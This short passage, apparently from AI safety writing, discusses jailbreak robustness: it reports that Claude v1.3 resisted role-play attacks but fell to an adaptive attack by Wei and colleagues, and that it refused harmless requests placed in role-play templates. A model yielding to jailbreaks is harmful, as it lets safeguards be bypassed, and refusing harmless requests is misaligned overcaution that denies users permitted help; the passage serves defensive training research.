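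Safety training on one attack family may do little to protect against others. Claude v1.3 resisted role-play attacks, but an adaptive attack by Wei and colleagues succeeded on every request. The model also refused a harmless request placed in the role-play templates, so it had probably learned to refuse the templates themselves. A developer who adds attack prompts from a family missing from the training data should also add harmless requests in the same templates, so that the model does not learn the same shortcut.
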